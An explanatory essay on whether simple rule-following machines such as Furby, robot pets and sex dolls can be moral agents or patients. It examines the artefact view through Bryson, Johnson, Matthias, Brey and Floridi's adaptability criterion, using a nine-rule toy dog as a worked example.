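# The Moral Status of Simple Machines That Respond to Touch and Voice

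## What simple responsive machines are and what is asked about them

A simple responsive machine is a device that reacts to touch, sound or speech by following preset rules, with little or no ability to change those rules through experience. Examples include talking toys, many robot pets, and sex dolls that move or make a sound when handled. People name these machines, talk to them and often hesitate to hit them. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies this hesitation. Some hold that such a machine can neither do wrong nor be wronged, and that every moral question about it is really about a manufactured object and the people who design, sell and use it. Others think this view leaves something out, but they disagree about what.

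Many of these machines count as social robots. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm et al., 2023) reports that a robot is usually defined as an embodied machine that takes in information through sensors and responds through actuators, such as motors, to carry out some task. A social robot is one designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways. A common shorthand for what any robot does is "sense, plan, act", but a simple responsive machine does almost no planning. Its program looks up the response to each input in a table written at the factory.

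### How a touch becomes a response

The best documented example is Furby, a furry toy, half owl and half hamster, that went on sale for $35 in 1998. *How Old Is Your Furby?* (Spicer, 2023) describes how the toy responded to touch, light and sound, and how an electric motor with cams and gears moved its eyes, mouth and ears. The makers attached the toy's program to their patent application, so anyone can trace how it handles a single tickle. The program, by Hampton and Schulz (1998) in *Interactive Toy*, runs on a chip with 128 bytes of working memory.

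Pressing the toy's tummy closes a switch, which pulls one pin of the processor to a low voltage. The program checks its sensors in rotation. When it reaches the front switch and the pin is low, it checks a flag that records whether this press has already been handled, so that a hand resting on the tummy counts once. If the press is new, the program marks the front sensor as triggered and updates a hunger counter and a health counter. The hunger counter starts at 255, loses one for each sensor event and gains 32 for each feeding. Once it drops below 128, the toy begins to play lines about being hungry.

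The program then chooses a response. It has sixteen entries for a touch on the front. About half the time, it picks one at random from a group of eight. Otherwise, it takes the next of the other eight in order, starting over if about twelve seconds have passed since the last action. The toy then plays the stored sequence of motor positions and speech sounds that the entry points to.

The toy processes sound in a similar way. According to the patent application, also titled *Interactive Toy* (1999), the microphone feeds a filter that favours abrupt, high-pitched noises such as a clap. A second stage, whose sensitivity the circuit's designers set, turns any strong enough noise into a pulse for the processor. The pulse carries no words, so a clap and a sharp cry of "I love you" register as the same event if both cross the threshold. For light, the program keeps a ten-second moving average and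 reacts when the current reading differs from it.

The toy's response to an input also depends on its state. Silicon Chip's *What's Inside A Furby?* (2000) describes a sleeping Furby that didn't respond to loud noises or changes in light, so someone had to pick it up and tilt it to wake it.

### A toy dog with nine rules

The arguments are easier to test on a smaller machine, such as a toy dog with a touch switch in its back, a microphone and a timer. It has three states, which its designer has labelled asleep, calm and excited. The switch closes under a set pressure, the microphone circuit sends a pulse when a noise passes a set loudness, and the timer runs out after thirty seconds without either signal, then restarts. The designer has written down the next state and the output for each of the nine combinations of state and input.

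| Present state | Touch | Loud sound | Timer runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Calm; opens its eyes and yawns | Asleep; no output | Asleep; snores |
| Calm | Excited; wags its tail | Excited; barks | Asleep; lies down and closes its eyes |
| Excited | Calm; whimpers and lowers its head | Excited; barks and turns in a circle | Calm; sits |

When someone pats the sleeping dog three times, it yawns, wags its tail and whimpers. An observer would naturally say that the dog woke up, was pleased and then had had enough. That is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human or animal feelings and intentions to something that may have none. The table accounts for all three outputs without any reference to feelings. In the table, a pat and a kick are the same input, since both close the switch.

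Computer scientists call such a device a finite-state machine. Write S for the set of three states, I for the set of three inputs and O for the set of outputs. The table then amounts to two functions:

- δ: S × I → S, which gives the next state;
- λ: S × I → O, which gives the output.

For example, if the dog is calm and someone touches it, it becomes excited (δ(calm, touch) = excited) and wags its tail (λ(calm, touch) = wags its tail). An owner's touch or voice can change the dog's state but not δ or λ. The dog therefore lacks what this debate calls adaptability, a system's ability to change, through its interactions, the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

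If both are calm, a toy dog that a child has stroked every day for ten years will respond to whatever happens next exactly as a new one would, apart from differences due to wear and the seconds left on the timer. The stroking has left no other trace in the machine, though it may have changed the child a good deal.

### Cases near the border

Real products are less clear-cut, and Furby has two features that look like learning. The first is its language. A new Furby speaks "Furbish", an invented language, and gradually uses more of a human one. The patent application says that the toy will use more of the human language the more one plays with it, and describes this as "language learning". In the program, however, the change depends on a count of the responses the toy has played. The toy moves up one "age" every 512 responses. There are four ages, each with its own entries in the response tables,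 so the toy reaches the last age after 1,536 responses.

A Furby's shift to English follows a schedule, which is another rule fixed in advance, and doesn't depend on what anyone says to the toy. If no sensor fires for about thirty seconds, an awake Furby plays a line from its boredom table, and that line advances the counter behind the shift just as a response to a tickle does. A Furby that holds English phrases would come to speak English even in a household where everyone speaks Spanish.

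The second feature is learning, in the ordinary sense of the word, though of a narrow sort. If the toy makes a kissing sound when a child tickles its tummy, and the child then strokes its back twice each time, the toy comes to respond to tickling with that sound more often. Hampton and Schulz set aside memory for this. For each of eight kinds of sensor event, the toy stores which of sixteen responses is favoured and a count that governs how often to play it. The child can later replace one trick with another. Experience can change how often the toy plays the responses its makers wrote, but it cannot add new ones.

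Whether a machine changes its rules depends partly on how one describes it. A trained Furby's favoured response is part of the machine's state, so a large enough table, listing every possible setting of its memory, would describe the Furby without any change of rules. Such a table could also describe any computer program with a finite memory, however much the program learned. This dependence on description matters when philosophers make adaptability a condition of agency. For sorting products, it is enough to ask roughly how much of a machine's behaviour can change with experience.

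By that measure, Paro, a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, is a borderline case. Takanori Shibata began designing it in Japan in 1993, and care homes use it mainly with people who have dementia. It has twelve touch sensors under its fur and three microphones. It moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when someone strokes it, and it makes the cries of a real seal. Shibata also designed it to learn names, including its own, and to learn which actions bring a favourable reaction. Paro therefore adjusts its behaviour, unlike the toy dog. But when it learns its name, it only gains a new trigger for the same seal-like behaviour.

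Some robot dogs fit the class of simple responsive machines better than others. A cheap toy puppy that barks at a clap belongs to it. Sony's AIBO was first sold in 1999 and relaunched in 2018, and the later version is a poor example because it sends data to remote servers and its behaviour develops according to how its owner treats it.

Sex robots vary in the same way. Nyholm et al. call the current ones "fairly rudimentary". A doll that plays one of its recorded phrases when someone presses a sensor is a simple responsive machine, whatever its shape. A doll is not one if it passes its owner's words to a language model, a program that computes likely next words from a huge body of text.

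A simple responsive machine can have many states, counters, timers and random choices, provided that its makers stored both its responses and the rules for selecting them. It no longer qualifies if it learns new responses or rules from experience. A teddy bear doesn't qualify because it responds to nothing, nor does a puppet, because a person chooses each of its movements.

### Agents, patients and two kinds of duty

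A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be right or wrong and who, on most accounts, can be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, because its interests count for its own sake. In this report, having moral status means being a moral patient.

Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?* (2009), calls the two roles moral "producers", who owe something to the moral community, and moral "consumers", who are owed something by it. Something can have one role without the other. Chickens, on a common view, have no duties, yet people have duties towards them. Torrance also imagines a robot soldier that has no consciousness but decides for itself when to fire. One might hold it responsible for its decisions and still think that nobody owes it any care. The toy dog makes no decisions of that weight, but the example shows why an argument that answers one question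 about a machine may not answer the other.

Two further terms are used mainly to discuss moral patients. An interest is something that makes a being better off when satisfied and worse off when frustrated. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think that only sentient beings have interests. Others think plants have interests too, since they can flourish or wither, though as far as anyone knows they feel neither.

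People easily blur these distinctions when they talk about toys such as Furby. The *Interactive Toy* patent application describes the toy as "programmed to want the child to play with it and care for it". Furby's hunger is a number in its program that falls as people play with the toy. The program cannot settle whether that fall is bad for Furby, as starvation is bad for a dog or drought is bad for a tree.

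If simple responsive machines were moral patients, people would have a strong reason not to harm them, a somewhat weaker reason to help them, and a reason to weigh their interests fairly against the comparable interests of others. Someone who left a Furby in a cupboard for years, for example, would need to justify doing so.

People can, however, have duties that involve a thing without owing the thing anything. Torrance's examples are a sleek sports car and an exquisite painting, which people may value highly without having duties of care or respect towards them. Similarly, a visitor who smashes a neighbour's toy dog wrongs the neighbour, to whom the duty not to smash it was owed. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, meaning one that concerns how a thing is treated but is owed to someone else, such as other people or oneself. One way to tell an indirect duty from a duty owed to the thing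 itself is to ask who could rightly complain if the duty were broken. Indirect duties can be very strict, so a strong feeling that one must not damage something is poor evidence that the thing itself has moral status.

### The three claims

The artefact view, which the rest of the discussion tests, combines three claims about simple responsive machines.

1. Such a machine is not a moral agent. Nothing it does is right or wrong, and it cannot bear responsibility.
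2. Such a machine is not a moral patient. Nothing that anyone does to it wrongs it.
3. The ethics that remains concerns made objects and the people who design, sell and use them.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Someone who defines agency by outward behaviour might reject the first and accept the second. Someone who grants interests to anything organised towards a goal might do the opposite.

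The third claim fails if either of the other two does, but it needs some care even when both hold. According to Torrance, if robots are viewed as tools, robot ethics covers responsibilities "towards the human community and the environment". Those responsibilities extend beyond the people who handle the product. A bystander startled by the toy has a stake in how it works, and so does someone who lives next to the dump where its batteries end up. The third claim can sensibly be read as specifying whose conduct is in question while leaving open how many others that conduct may affect.

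Suppose the toy dog barks at a slammed door and startles a grandfather, who falls. His furious grandson kicks the dog, and it whimpers. On the artefact view, the dog did nothing wrong by barking and was not wronged by the kick. The remaining questions are whether the designer made the bark too loud, whether the seller should have warned buyers about it, and how kicking the dog affects the boy.

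## The view that they are artefacts and that only people answer for them

People who hold the artefact view can argue for it by elimination.

1. Whatever enters ethics does so as an agent, as a patient, or as an object of someone's conduct, meaning something that a person makes, sells, uses or destroys.
2. A simple responsive machine is not an agent.
3. It is not a patient either.
4. So it enters ethics only as an object of someone's conduct.

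The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It also fits how people think about ordinary objects. A kitchen knife raises moral questions because someone can stab a neighbour with it, sell it to a child or leave it in a cot, but nobody thinks the knife is guilty or deserves protection. Defenders of the artefact view see no reason why a switch, a microphone and a table of nine entries should change this.

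They can also explain why the toy dog seems different from the knife. Its designer chose a whimper because people respond to whimpers. An animal's whimper is some evidence of pain because pain usually causes it. The toy's whimper comes from a line in a table, and the toy would whimper in response to a loud sound if the designer had written the table that way.

### Bryson on ownership and choice

Joanna Bryson, a researcher in artificial intelligence, has given two separate arguments for treating robots as artefacts. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and explicitly not persons. It starts from the fact that people design, make, own and operate robots, and set their goals either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire them. Bryson therefore treats damage by a robot like damage by any other tool. The operator is normally responsible,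 but the manufacturer is if poor manufacture caused the fault.

She applies the same reasoning to the robot's supposed suffering. A robot can be frustrated only if someone gives it goals it cannot reach, and it can mind this only if someone programs it to find frustration distressing. In her view, people can abuse a robot only as they can abuse a car, a piano or a couch, by damaging it wastefully. She writes that people have obligations "regarding robots, but not really to them".

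Bryson says builders should keep things that way by continuously backing up a robot's memory and mass-producing its body, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a burning building. The toy dog already meets this standard. If it burns, its owner can buy another, and the only information lost is which of three states the dog was in and how many seconds were left on its timer.

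People can wrong something they made or own. Parents make children, and slaveholders wronged the people they owned. Bryson accepts this, since she also says that it would be wrong to build robots to which people owed personhood, a warning that would be pointless if being an artefact ruled out moral status. Her argument depends on the designer's control over what goes into the machine. The toy dog's designers have nearly complete control, but someone who suspects that the state labelled "excited" involves a feeling will want a further argument. Ownership and design support the claim that people answer for the machine better than they support the claim that it has no interests.

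Her second argument avoids this problem by treating moral status as something societies decide. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, grants that a society could make artefacts into moral patients, since some already treat particular books and flags that way, but she asks whether it should. Because people make both their ethical systems and their machines, they have to decide both what status to give a machine and what status to design it to deserve. She wants the resulting ethics to be coherent and to disturb existing norms as little as possible.

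She then considers who would gain. People would mainly get the flattering feeling of having built something to which they owe duties, although she allows that treating very complex systems as agents might one day make them easier to control. But sellers and operators could avoid responsibility, and customers might spend on a robot what their children or parents need. The machines would gain nothing from a design that made them fear injury or long for status. She therefore recommends withholding both roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that she later defined a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions", which makes explicit that society chooses what counts as one.

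This argument supports a policy, but the artefact view makes a claim of fact. If moral status were entirely a matter of choice, a society that gave it to toy dogs would be unwise but not mistaken. Critics can also object that a society cannot make a being's suffering unimportant by deciding not to count it. Bryson answers that builders can leave suffering out of their machines, and she thinks they have always done so. That requires builders to know how to leave it out, which is much easier to believe of a toy with three states than of a machine with a complicated inner life.

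Bryson considers a cautious proposal by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to grant the rights of agency to anything whose behaviour people can best understand by treating it as intentional, because wrongly dismissing a sentient being would be a serious mistake. She replies that the opposite mistake also does harm, since people have limited time and attention for one another. The toy dog hardly tests this disagreement. Anyone with its table can predict its behaviour perfectly without mentioning beliefs or wants, so Dennett's proposal gives it little protection.

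### Johnson on machines as parts of human action

Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, gives a fuller argument that such machines are not agents. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), takes five conditions for action from the philosophical literature:

1. There is an agent with mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
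3. The inner state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, who can be helped or harmed.

A robot dog's bark that frightens a child meets the last four conditions. The dog's state and the pulse from its microphone cause the bark, and the sound reaches the child and upsets her. But the dog has no mental states of the required kind, because "calm" is the designer's name for a value in its memory.

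Johnson puts most weight on intending to act. She imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something, and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John forms the intention to shoot. Johnson attributes this difference to human freedom. Two toy dogs in the same state could not differ in this way if they received the same input. Furby chooses randomly among responses, but drawing a random number isn't forming an intention.

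Johnson's appeal to freedom is open to dispute. She calls the non-deterministic side of human behaviour "somewhat mysterious", and many philosophers think that people could be responsible even if earlier causes determined everything they did. But the case against the toy dog does not depend on freedom, because a device with no beliefs or desires has nothing from which to form an intention.

Johnson says that a computer system has "intentionality", meaning that its designer set it up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, much as a mathematical function does. In the toy dog, those functions are δ and λ. A stick also behaves predictably when someone swings it, but nobody designed it to. When a person uses an artefact, the designer's intentions, the artefact's built-in tendencies and the user's intentions together produce the result. Johnson therefore does not regard artefacts as morally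 neutral, and she calls computer systems "moral entities" while denying that they are moral agents.

Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. No one is operating it, and neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why it was in that field and why any sufficient weight would set it off. Johnson resists calling the mine autonomous because that would make it seem like a natural hazard. She also has a practical worry that people who treat machines as independent agents may lose sight of the human choices behind them and come to think that nobody can steer technology.

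### Tracing one bark

The toy dog offers a similar case with a smaller harm. Suppose a four-year-old is holding the dog, in its calm state, close to her face when her uncle claps. The dog barks and she screams. Her scream triggers the microphone, so the dog, now excited, barks again and turns in a circle. Each scream sets off another bark. Her father pats the dog, which whimpers and becomes calm, but it barks at her next scream. The excited dog will fall asleep, and so stop reacting to noise, only after a full minute without a touch or a loud sound.

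Several people made this possible, and each of them could be at fault in a different way.

| Person | What that person controlled | When the fright would be that person's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The entries in the table and the intended loudness of the bark | The designer could have foreseen the loop and prevented it |
| Maker | The parts and the testing | A faulty speaker made the bark louder than the design allowed |
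| Seller | The advice and warnings given to buyers | The seller recommended the dog for small children despite complaints |
| User | Where and how to use the dog | The uncle clapped in order to make her jump |

These faults can occur together. The uncle may have been unkind and the bark too loud.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the usual rule for dividing responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its operator. The operator answers for what the machine does while it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. An operating manual transfers control to the operator by explaining what to expect. Everyone already knows what to expect from a candle, so someone who burns down a house with an ordinary one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

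The barking loop fits this rule badly. Every entry in the table worked as specified, so the family would seem to be responsible. But few parents who read "barks at loud sounds" in a manual would expect a toy that barks at a crying child until she stops. The designer could have found the loop by reading two entries of the table. Since Matthias bases responsibility on control, his reasoning supports adding to the rule that the designer answers for a harmful specification when users could not reasonably have foreseen the harm.

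It could also be that nobody was at fault. Perhaps the bark was quiet, the warnings were clear, and no one knew that the child was terrified of dogs. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars by radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, no one is to blame, and society bears the loss. The artefact view is compatible with such cases because it implies only that any fault lies with people, not that someone is always at fault.

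### Two meanings of "reduces to"

Defenders of the artefact view often say that the ethics of these machines "reduces to" the ethics of objects and the people around them. They might mean only that nothing anyone does to the machine wrongs it, or they might mean, more strongly, that the machine raises no moral question that a kettle or a kitchen knife doesn't already raise. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, since a kettle can't be wronged, but the reverse doesn't hold, because a toy dog could raise new moral questions even if it couldn't be wronged.

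Bryson's own work gives reason to doubt the stronger claim. She says that responsibility for a robot's actions should be no different from responsibility for any other tool. Yet she also thinks that builders should avoid giving robots a human form where they can, and that owners should know their robots don't suffer. No one expects piano makers to give their customers that assurance. She also complains that companies have exploited people's empathy for tamagotchis, which are pocket-sized digital pets, and she supports the British principles of robotics, under which a robot's appearance should not deceive people into thinking it deserves empathy. These questions are about how people treat other people, but they arise because the machine behaves as if it had needs.

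A defender could reply that none of this is new, since dolls, puppets and sentimental films also invite sympathy for things that feel nothing, and advertisers have long exploited sympathy. This reply has some force, but it weakens the defender's original claim, which compared the toy dog with a kettle rather than with a doll or a film. Unlike the toy dog, a doll also doesn't whimper at the moment a child squeezes it. Whether that timing matters morally depends partly on how it affects people, which experiments can investigate.

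The artefact view is best understood as the claim that nobody wrongs the machine. Its defenders lose little by giving up the stronger claim that mistreating the machine is no different from mistreating any other object. If a child kicks a toy dog, his parents can have a reason to talk to him about it that they wouldn't have if he had kicked a kettle.

### Do artefacts need a moral role of their own?

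The argument by elimination assumed that a thing can be relevant to ethics in only three ways, but the philosopher Philip Brey's work suggests there may be a fourth. His *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014) responds to writers who call ordinary artefacts moral agents. The sociologist Bruno Latour, for example, pointed out that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule about driving slowly. Johnson once used similar language, in a 2004 paper with Thomas Powers that gave practical reasons for calling artefacts agents.

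Brey agrees that artefacts shape what people do, but thinks calling them agents hides important differences. People can argue with a police officer, but they can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. It would also be false to say that a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to, since the designers and traffic controllers had that intention. In the same way, a robot dog barks at loud sounds because its designer meant it to, not because it intends to warn us.

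He proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A factor is positive or negative according to some moral principle, and it can be intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor in safe driving, and a pothole that happens to slow cars is an accidental one. Some factors affect outcomes directly, and others affect how people behave.

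On this scheme, the toy dog's bark is a negative factor in the child's distress, and an accidental one if the designer meant it to amuse. If the designer included the whimper to teach children to handle pets gently, it is an intentional factor that acts on behaviour. It would be positive if children did become gentler, and negative if they squeezed harder to hear it again. Only evidence about children can show which it is, whatever the designer hoped.

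Brey places moral factors within what he calls structural ethics, the study of how whole arrangements of people and things produce good or bad results and how to redesign them. He means it to complement the ethics of individual conduct. Only human beings bear responsibility in his account.

This departs from the argument by elimination as it stands. Suppose again that nobody was at fault for the child's fright. One can still judge that the arrangement was bad and that a quieter bark would be better, without judging anyone's past conduct. Brey's example is a computer network that gives some users extra bandwidth at random. He regards it as less just than a network that treats users equally, even though it doesn't make anybody behave better or worse. If judgements like these belong to ethics, a thing can be relevant to ethics as a cause of good or bad results, and the list in the first premise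 was incomplete.

The artefact view survives Brey's correction, which is better seen as a refinement. Something can be a moral factor without being a moral agent or patient, and the people who act on Brey's findings are always designers, regulators, parents or others who can change the arrangement. His account conflicts with the idea that tools are neutral and only their use matters morally, but the artefact view does not depend on that idea, and Johnson had already rejected it.

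The concept's own weakness is its breadth. The clap, the bark, the uncle and the child's fear of dogs are all moral factors in the same event. The family can learn from this label that the toy contributed, but not how much, or whom they should complain to.

### When responsibility spreads over many people

The family may find it hard to complain to anyone, because one company may have written the program, another built the circuit, and a third put its name on the box. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Critics of the artefact view can use this problem to argue that if only people answer for these machines, there may in practice be nobody who answers for them.

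The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the Therac-25 to illustrate the problem. This computer-controlled radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak investigation of the first accidents. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

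Defenders of the artefact view can reply that a machine's behaviour is traceable when it follows fixed rules. Matthias describes a traditional programmer who writes every instruction and can explain each one, so an observer can check the explanation and find the error. By contrast, he imagines an advanced version of the robot dog AIBO that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias thinks that in such cases it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible, because nobody had enough control. Johnson disagrees. She considers a program that learns better ways to break into computers, and argues that its designer and user remain responsible for taking a risk with something they didn't fully understand. This disagreement doesn't apply to the toy dog, because it doesn't learn.

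Being able to trace the toy dog's behaviour only partly helps the family work out who is responsible. The Therac-25 did not learn either, and investigators could study its software, but they still found it hard to assign blame because they had to establish how the people involved had divided the work and what each of them should have noticed. The toy dog's table shows why it kept barking at the child, but someone would have to look at emails, test reports and complaints to find out whether the designer warned the company about the loop, or whether a manager decided that fixing it would cost too much.

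What people know also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an early programmer who released a self-copying program, or "worm", as an experiment and was surprised by how fast it spread. His surprise might have excused him then, but it wouldn't excuse anyone now. Similarly, the toy company could plausibly say that it had not foreseen the first child's fright, but it could not say the same about a later child's after fifty letters from parents.

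Blaming the machine would not help with any of this. Bryson points to unstaffed railway stations, where a train may miss a scheduled stop early on a Sunday and nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. Removing the staff makes the railway company harder to reach but does not make the ticket machine responsible. If a toy company told the family that the dog was to blame, the family would be in the same position as that passenger. The company could end the loop in every new dog by changing one entry in the table, so that an excited dog stays silent when it detects a loud sound.

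## Whether a machine with fixed rules can be a moral agent

Johnson excludes the toy dog from agency because it has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Floridi and Sanders (2004), by contrast, defend a "mind-less morality" in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi later restated the argument at greater length in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). If they are right, the toy dog's lack of a mind doesn't settle whether it is a moral agent.

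Floridi starts from what he sees as an imbalance. Since the 1960s, environmental philosophers have argued for more and more moral patients, including animals and the land itself, while the class of moral agents has stayed almost entirely human. He thinks this places ever more responsibility on individual people at a time when it is getting harder to find the right person, both because of the problem of many hands and because programs running on the same system interact in ways that nobody can foresee. He therefore proposes to treat some artificial systems as sources of good and evil in their own right. (He also thinks that every informational object has some worth, but that is a claim about patients, not agents.)

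### Three criteria and a short video

On this account, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Floridi compares this to Alan Turing's test for intelligence. Turing chose a typed conversation as the only evidence and asked how a machine would have to perform in it, instead of defining intelligence.

At a very general level, an agent is any system that has an effect on its surroundings. An earthquake then counts as much as a person does, so Floridi and Sanders add three criteria:

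- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

To show what each criterion adds, Floridi imagines watching various things through a video camera for thirty seconds, knowing nothing else about them. He sorts them as follows.

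| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | No | Yes | None given |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox, mill |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A human being |

Only the last row describes an agent. The juggernaut is a huge processional vehicle that crushes whatever is in its path. The rock's place in the table depends on the length of the video. If the camera ran for centuries, it would show wind and rain wearing the rock away, and the rock would count as interactive.

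Some of the table's entries fit the definitions badly. If adaptability means that interactions change the rules, a solar system that doesn't interact with anything can't be adaptable. The thermostat's entry is also puzzling, because a few pages later Floridi says that a more elaborate thermostat, which also monitors hospital patients, is neither autonomous nor adaptable. The table is a useful illustration, but it doesn't show that observers would agree on how to apply the criteria.

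### Where the toy dog falls

The toy dog is interactive. A touch changes its state, and its bark can make a child scream.

The dog is also autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, because its timer can trigger a change from within. The dog's table lists "timer runs out" as an input alongside touch and loud sound, but the timer is inside the dog. If a calm dog is filmed for thirty seconds without a touch or a loud noise, it will lie down and close its eyes during the video with no visible trigger. If someone pats it every ten seconds, the timer never runs out, and the same dog doesn't look autonomous.

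This is much weaker than what "autonomy" usually means. The dog doesn't choose its own aims or resist anyone's orders. A pendulum is also autonomous in this sense, and a toymaker can make almost any device autonomous by adding a cheap clock.

The dog is not adaptable because its table never changes, so it belongs in the row with the juggernaut and is not an agent. Floridi treats antivirus software in much the same way. The software runs by itself and offers to repair, isolate or delete infected files, but he calls it only "almost agent-like" because it isn't adaptable at the obvious level of abstraction. He mentions one talking toy, Bandai's interactive doll Primo Puel, which had sold more than a million copies since 2000, but he doesn't test it against the criteria.

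Adaptability is the only one of the three criteria that excludes the toy dog, so the case for excluding it depends on whether adaptability marks a real difference between machines.

### A learning machine made of matchboxes

Floridi's main example of adaptability is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from matchboxes and coloured beads. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1963), Michie says that the machine always plays first and has one box for each of the 287 essentially different positions it can face. Floridi gives the number as 304. Each colour of bead stands for a move to a particular square.

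To find the machine's move, someone takes the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. A V-shaped partition at the front stops one bead, and the bead's colour gives the move. After the human opponent replies, the process repeats with the box for the new position until the game ends.

The operator then adjusts every box used in that game. In Michie's first tournament, the rules were:

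- after a defeat, remove the bead that was played;
- after a draw, add one bead of the same colour;
- after a win, add three.

The opening box, for example, starts with four beads in each of three colours, with one colour for each essentially different first move. The chance of drawing gold, the colour for the centre square, is 4/12, or about 33%. If the machine opens in the centre, a win raises that chance to 7/15, or about 47%, and a loss lowers it to 3/11, or about 27%. The boxes for the machine's fourth move start with only one bead of each colour, so a single defeat can remove a move for good. Michie wanted late moves to change faster because they are more likely to be responsible for the result.

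Floridi describes Menace at three levels of abstraction.

| What the observer sees | Is Menace adaptable? |
|---|---|
| One game | No, because one game can't show a change in how it plays |
| A long series of games | Yes, because its way of choosing moves changes |
| The games, the beads and the written instructions | No, because the instructions stay the same and only the beads change |

An observer who can see the beads regards them as part of the machine's state. The rule "draw a bead at random from the right box" never changes, and neither do the rules for adding and removing beads. Floridi accepts that Menace is therefore an agent to someone who watches a tournament but not to someone who also examines the boxes. He thinks the tournament view is often the natural one for modern software, because companies usually prevent users from reading the code.

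### A dog that changes after a hundred strokes

The same thing happens with a much simpler machine. Suppose the toy dog's designer adds a counter that goes up by one with each stroke and stops at 100. Until the counter reaches 100, the dog behaves as before, so touching it when it is excited calms it and makes it whimper. After that, the same touch leaves it excited and makes it play the recorded phrase "Again! Again!"

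An owner who plays with the dog for a month would naturally say that it used to dislike too much stroking and has learned to enjoy it. Over that month, the owner's strokes have changed the rule that takes the dog from one state to the next. At this level of abstraction, the dog is adaptable. Since it is also interactive and autonomous, it meets all three criteria.

The designer sees something else. Let *n* be the number on the counter. The dog's full state is now a pair, such as (excited, 57), and the new function for the next state, δ′, includes these two lines:

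- δ′((excited, *n*), touch) = (calm, *n* + 1), if *n* is less than 100;
- δ′((excited, 100), touch) = (excited, 100).

The dog has 3 × 101 = 303 possible states and three inputs, so the complete table has 909 entries instead of nine. The designer wrote them all before the dog left the factory, and stroking the dog doesn't change any of them. At this level, the hundredth stroke only moves the dog into a part of the table it had not reached before.

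Critics can use the counter against Floridi and Sanders's adaptability criterion. If they judge adaptability by behaviour over a month, a toymaker can turn a toy into an agent by adding a few bits of memory. If they judge it by the full table, the toy isn't an agent, but neither is Menace or any other learning program whose code and memory someone can read. The criterion then excludes machines that Floridi and Sanders wanted to include.

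Floridi would probably accept that the dog is an agent at the owner's level. He says the same of SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure beneath it. But he also holds that an observer chooses a level of abstraction for a purpose and has to justify the choice. In his view, most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level.

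This leaves open which level to use when deciding who is responsible for the dog's behaviour. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, address this by separating the user's view from the designer's. They ask whether anything can modify the table that controls the machine. In their view, a machine with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They think the designer would still have a strong moral responsibility even if the machine could rewrite its whole table. The toy dog's table is unmodifiable with or without the counter, since the counter only selects among entries the designer wrote.

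The designer's view seems right for this purpose. If the owner's view decided the matter, the dog would stop being an agent when the company published its table, even though the dog itself had not changed. A company could also make its product a moral agent by keeping the code secret, which would be strange.

Floridi doubts that a machine stops being a moral agent merely because its behaviour, described in enough detail, traces back to its designer. Neuroscience might one day describe people just as completely, and by the same reasoning nobody would then be a moral agent. This is a good reason not to deny that a machine is a moral agent just because it only follows rules. But it does little to show that the toy dog is one, because a complete description of a person would presumably still include her weighing up what to do, whereas the 909 entries include no such deliberation.

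A better response is to treat adaptability as a matter of degree. The counter dog can follow only two sets of rules, one before the hundredth stroke and one after it, and gentle and rough strokes have the same effect. Menace changes differently after a win than after a loss, so two copies that play different opponents can end up playing differently, and Michie did not have to work out in advance how either would play. This difference between the machines remains even when someone can see every bead.

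The counter therefore weakens adaptability as a sharp test of agency, but adaptability can still help compare machines by degree. By any reasonable measure, the original toy dog scores zero and the counter dog scores only slightly higher.

### Good and evil without blame

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines a hospital security camera that shows two agents, H and W, looking after a patient. Both respond to her condition, act without waiting for a stimulus and revise their methods based on past treatments. H kills her and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial. He argues that an observer who can't tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

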